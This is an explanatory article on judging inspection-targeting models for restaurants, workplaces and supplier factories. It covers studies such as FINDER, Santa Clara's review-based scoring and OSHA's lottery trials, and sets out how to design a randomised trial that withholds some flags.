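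The simulated schedule put all 99 restaurants last visited by the strictest group of inspectors among its first 234 inspections. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99 for a critical violation, and that 43% rate is about three times the average in the training data. A buyer who saw only that hit rate would think the model was excellent.

Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, compared restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited and concluded that the inspectors, rather than dirtier restaurants, caused the gap. (They describe the feature as the group making the current visit, not the previous one.) Because each group worked mainly in certain areas, the model's schedule favoured some parts of the city. Inspectors had found violations at about the same time everywhere under the original schedule, but under the model's schedule they found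 them earlier than average in four of the city's nine regions and later in five, two of them by at least 10 days.

Retraining the model without the inspector groups did not clearly fix the regional gap, because other features were correlated with the inspectors. Ranking restaurants separately within each group's list worked better, nearly eliminating the largest gaps, but lost some of the improvement in speed. A brand that hires several audit firms could similarly rank factories separately for each firm, so that a factory does not get a high score just because its auditor is strict.

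The gain of 7.4 days may be overstated. The simulation assumed that a violation found in late October would also have been present in early September, but temperature violations were more common in summer. Singh and colleagues add that the schedule would have sent the strictest inspectors out first and left the others waiting.

Results after the launch were no clearer. Kannan and colleagues found that the share of violations rose in both routine inspections and those prompted by complaints. If the model had caught problems earlier, the share in complaint inspections should have stayed the same or fallen. City staff said that changes to the inspection programme could explain the rise. Comparing the years before and after a launch can't separate the model's effect from such changes.

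### FINDER and the value of blind inspectors

Inspectors who tested FINDER, a system built by Google and Harvard researchers, did not know which restaurants it had flagged (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018, *Machine-learned epidemiology*). FINDER used anonymous data from people who had agreed to share their location. It identified web searches that suggested food poisoning, then found which restaurants the searchers had visited in the previous three days. A restaurant's score depended on the share of its visitors who later made such searches.

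In 2016 and 2017, health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago inspected 132 restaurants that the FINDER model had flagged. They judged 69 of them (52.3%) unsafe, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. In Chicago, inspectors judged 52.1% of the restaurants flagged by FINDER unsafe, compared with 39.4% of those inspected after customer complaints. The researchers suggest that people often blame the last place they ate. In 38% of the cases that FINDER linked to a restaurant, the likely source was an earlier meal.

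The researchers describe flagged restaurants as 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe as all others inspected, but that figure is an odds ratio. Of the flagged restaurants, 52.3% were unsafe, compared with 24.7% of the others, so flagged restaurants were about 2.1 times as likely to be unsafe.

The blinding makes the FINDER test stronger evidence than Chicago's simulation, but nobody assigned restaurants to the two groups at random. FINDER also sent inspectors only to restaurants with the strongest signals, while routine inspections had to cover all restaurants. A fairer comparison would have used an equally short list from the city's own model.

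The results give little information about recall. Sadilek and colleagues acknowledge that FINDER missed unsafe restaurants that complaints had uncovered. Its false positives wasted little effort, because many of the visits they prompted counted as the restaurant's compulsory inspection for the year. But a factory audit that finds nothing rarely saves the buyer another visit.

### Eight closures in Santa Clara

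An October 2026 study from Santa Clara County, California, shows how impressive figures can rest on very few cases. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, wanted to catch restaurants that deteriorate soon after a good inspection. Their score is

(100 − last inspection score) × e^(−0.01t) + points for new customer reviews,

where t is the number of days since the inspection. A language model decides whether each review describes a safety risk, and the points depend on its confidence and the severity of the complaint.

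The researchers tested the score on eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. Past inspections alone would have flagged none of them, partly because the inspection part of the score shrinks with time. A restaurant with a poor inspection score of 72 starts with 28 points but has less than one after a year. With reviews included, the system flagged seven of the eight, on average 117 days before they closed.

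The system caught seven closures but also flagged three comparison restaurants, for a precision of 7 / 10 = 0.70. The researchers then gave a single complaint against a restaurant with a good record only 30% of its full weight, or 60% if the complaint was severe and the language model was very confident. A second complaint restored the full weight. With this change, the system still caught seven closures but flagged only two comparison restaurants, so precision rose to 7 / 9 = 0.78.

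The whole improvement came from one restaurant, and the researchers had tuned the rule on the same eight closures used to test it. The rule wrongly flagged two of the six comparison restaurants, a false positive rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 78%. If 1% of a county's restaurants were heading for closure and the rule's error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the restaurants it flagged would be heading for closure.

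One of the seven successes is doubtful. A customer reported undercooked chicken and illness, and the county closed the restaurant 126 days later for vermin. The complaint may have reflected poor hygiene in general, but it didn't mention vermin.

In a separate test on 7,953 inspections, the researchers report that using their score, without reviews, found major violations 69 days sooner on average than inspecting restaurants in order of their last visit. But the new schedule covered only 30% of restaurants and caught 49% of the violations, while the old one covered all of them and caught 90%. The average time to detection can fall just because a schedule misses the violations that would have been found late. If one schedule finds four violations on days 100, 200, 300 and 400, its average is 250 days. A schedule that finds only the first two, on the same days, averages 150 days without finding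 anything sooner.

Bhat and colleagues raise a problem that also affects supplier reviews. A restaurant with a real infestation may read the complaint and clean up before an inspector arrives, so its records look the same as those of a restaurant that never had a problem. One of the two flagged comparison restaurants fits either explanation, because its inspection score later rose from 84 to 100. The researchers therefore describe 0.78 as agreement with closures rather than true precision, and propose a trial of acting on some flags and withholding others.

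### A trial that withholds some flags

A buyer could run such a trial as follows:

1. Remove every case that needs immediate action.
2. Choose the main outcome and the length of the trial before seeing any results.
3. Divide the remaining flags by lottery, keeping all sites of one company in the same group.
4. Visit one group at once and require repairs where needed. Take no action on the other group's flags.
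5. After six months, send inspectors to both groups without telling them which is which.
6. Compare the groups as the lottery assigned them, even if some visits did not go to plan.

The final inspections should alternate between the groups. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that food inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. A group visited mainly in the afternoon would therefore look cleaner than it is.

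Suppose 400 flags enter the trial, with these invented results.

| | Visited at once | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| In violation at the start | 38 of 200 | Unknown |
| In violation after six months | 10 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

Because a lottery formed the groups, the withheld group probably also began with about 38 violations. Around 14 of these ended without any action by the buyer. A reviewer who first visited after six months would have recorded those suppliers as false positives.

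The visits account for the difference between 24 and 10, which is also 14 violations, or 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 12). A buyer who looked only at the visited group would have credited the system with ending 28 violations, twice the estimated effect. The estimate of how many suppliers fixed their violations without a visit is less certain, and measuring it well would require a larger trial.

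The trial requires 600 visits. At two days each, that is a year's work for six reviewers, so it suits a large brand or several buyers working together. Adding a random sample of unflagged suppliers would also measure recall, but would cost more.

Tax officials in an Indian state have run something close to this trial. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find firms that exist only on paper, and withheld a random group of suspicious firms from inspection. The model was accurate in the field, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations cancelled or the tax recovered. A buyer who measured only precision would have missed this. The researchers attribute the lack of effect to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures.

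### What workplace inspections prevented

A shortage of inspectors can create a randomised trial, as it did in the US workplace safety programme that Johnson and colleagues studied. Each year OSHA, the safety agency, listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and, on a second list, about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random.

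The estimated benefit depends on the analysis. Johnson and colleagues' published estimate is that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. But *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the researchers' preplanned analysis found a drop of only 3% over four years at workplaces chosen by the lottery. That result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

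Part of the difference arises because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and later inspected 24% of the others. Dividing 3% by this gap of 56 percentage points gives a rough effect of 5% per inspection, still well below 9%. The evidence favours a real benefit, but its size is uncertain. A buyer should likewise report the analysis it originally planned and label any later ones as exploratory.

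An inspection can also change how harm is reported. Employers reported the injuries themselves. An inspection might have led them to keep fuller records, which would make it look harmful, or to hide injuries to avoid another visit, which would make it look effective. Johnson and colleagues concentrated on injuries that kept people off work, which are harder to leave out. A buyer that counts hotline calls has the same problem, since workers may call more after a visit just because they have begun to trust the hotline.

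An inspection can also affect sites that were not inspected. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* found that OSHA's visits also lowered injury rates at other workplaces of the same company. If those workplaces had been in the withheld group, the measured benefit would have been too small. The lottery should therefore assign all of a company's sites to the same group.

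As described earlier, OSHA could have prevented more injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, which aren't always the ones with the worst records. The same researchers explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a bad record may be out of date and that some employers respond to an inspection more than others.

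A system designed only to flag suppliers with high precision does not account for how they will respond to a visit. Suppose 30% of the factories in one group are in violation, but only 10% of those would make repairs after a visit. In another group, 15% are in violation and 60% of those would make repairs. Visiting 100 factories in the first group would find 30 violations and end three, while visiting 100 in the second would find 15 and end nine.

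### Whether it is fair to withhold a flag

Withholding a flag may leave workers in danger, so a buyer needs a good reason to do it. The best reason is that the buyer can't visit every flagged supplier anyway. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) gives the same reason for the American lottery, which gave every workplace on the list a chance of a visit. In the earlier example, a team of two could follow up only about 57 of 397 unexplained flags with a visit. Choosing some of those 57 by lottery would not reduce the number of visits.

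A lottery can still pass over urgent cases that the team could have picked out, so the buyer should use it only among flags of similar likelihood and severity. The buyer should never withhold a flag supported by specific evidence of forced labour, violence, child labour or a danger such as a locked exit. The buyer has to accept that the trial then can't measure how well the system handles the most serious cases.

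If the buyer has enough capacity to visit every supplier, it can delay some visits instead of cancelling them. It might visit half the suppliers in the first month and the rest in the third. It could also compare two kinds of action by sending the second group a letter, though the trial would then measure only how much a visit adds to a letter. OSHA's programme used both inspections and letters warning employers about their high injury rates, according to the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*.

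Most of the suppliers visited in the trial will have done nothing wrong, so the trial should test visits or help with repairs, never cancelled contracts. The buyer should also check whether visited suppliers lose orders or lay off workers. AISP reports that an earlier study of random inspections in California found fewer injuries and no detectable harm to firms' survival, payroll or employment.

Workers at the withheld sites have not agreed to wait, so a workers' organisation with no stake in the result should approve the plan and have the power to stop the trial. Hotlines must stay open, and any new report of serious harm should lead to an immediate visit, even if this weakens the comparison. The buyer must immediately deal with any violations that the final inspections find at the withheld sites.
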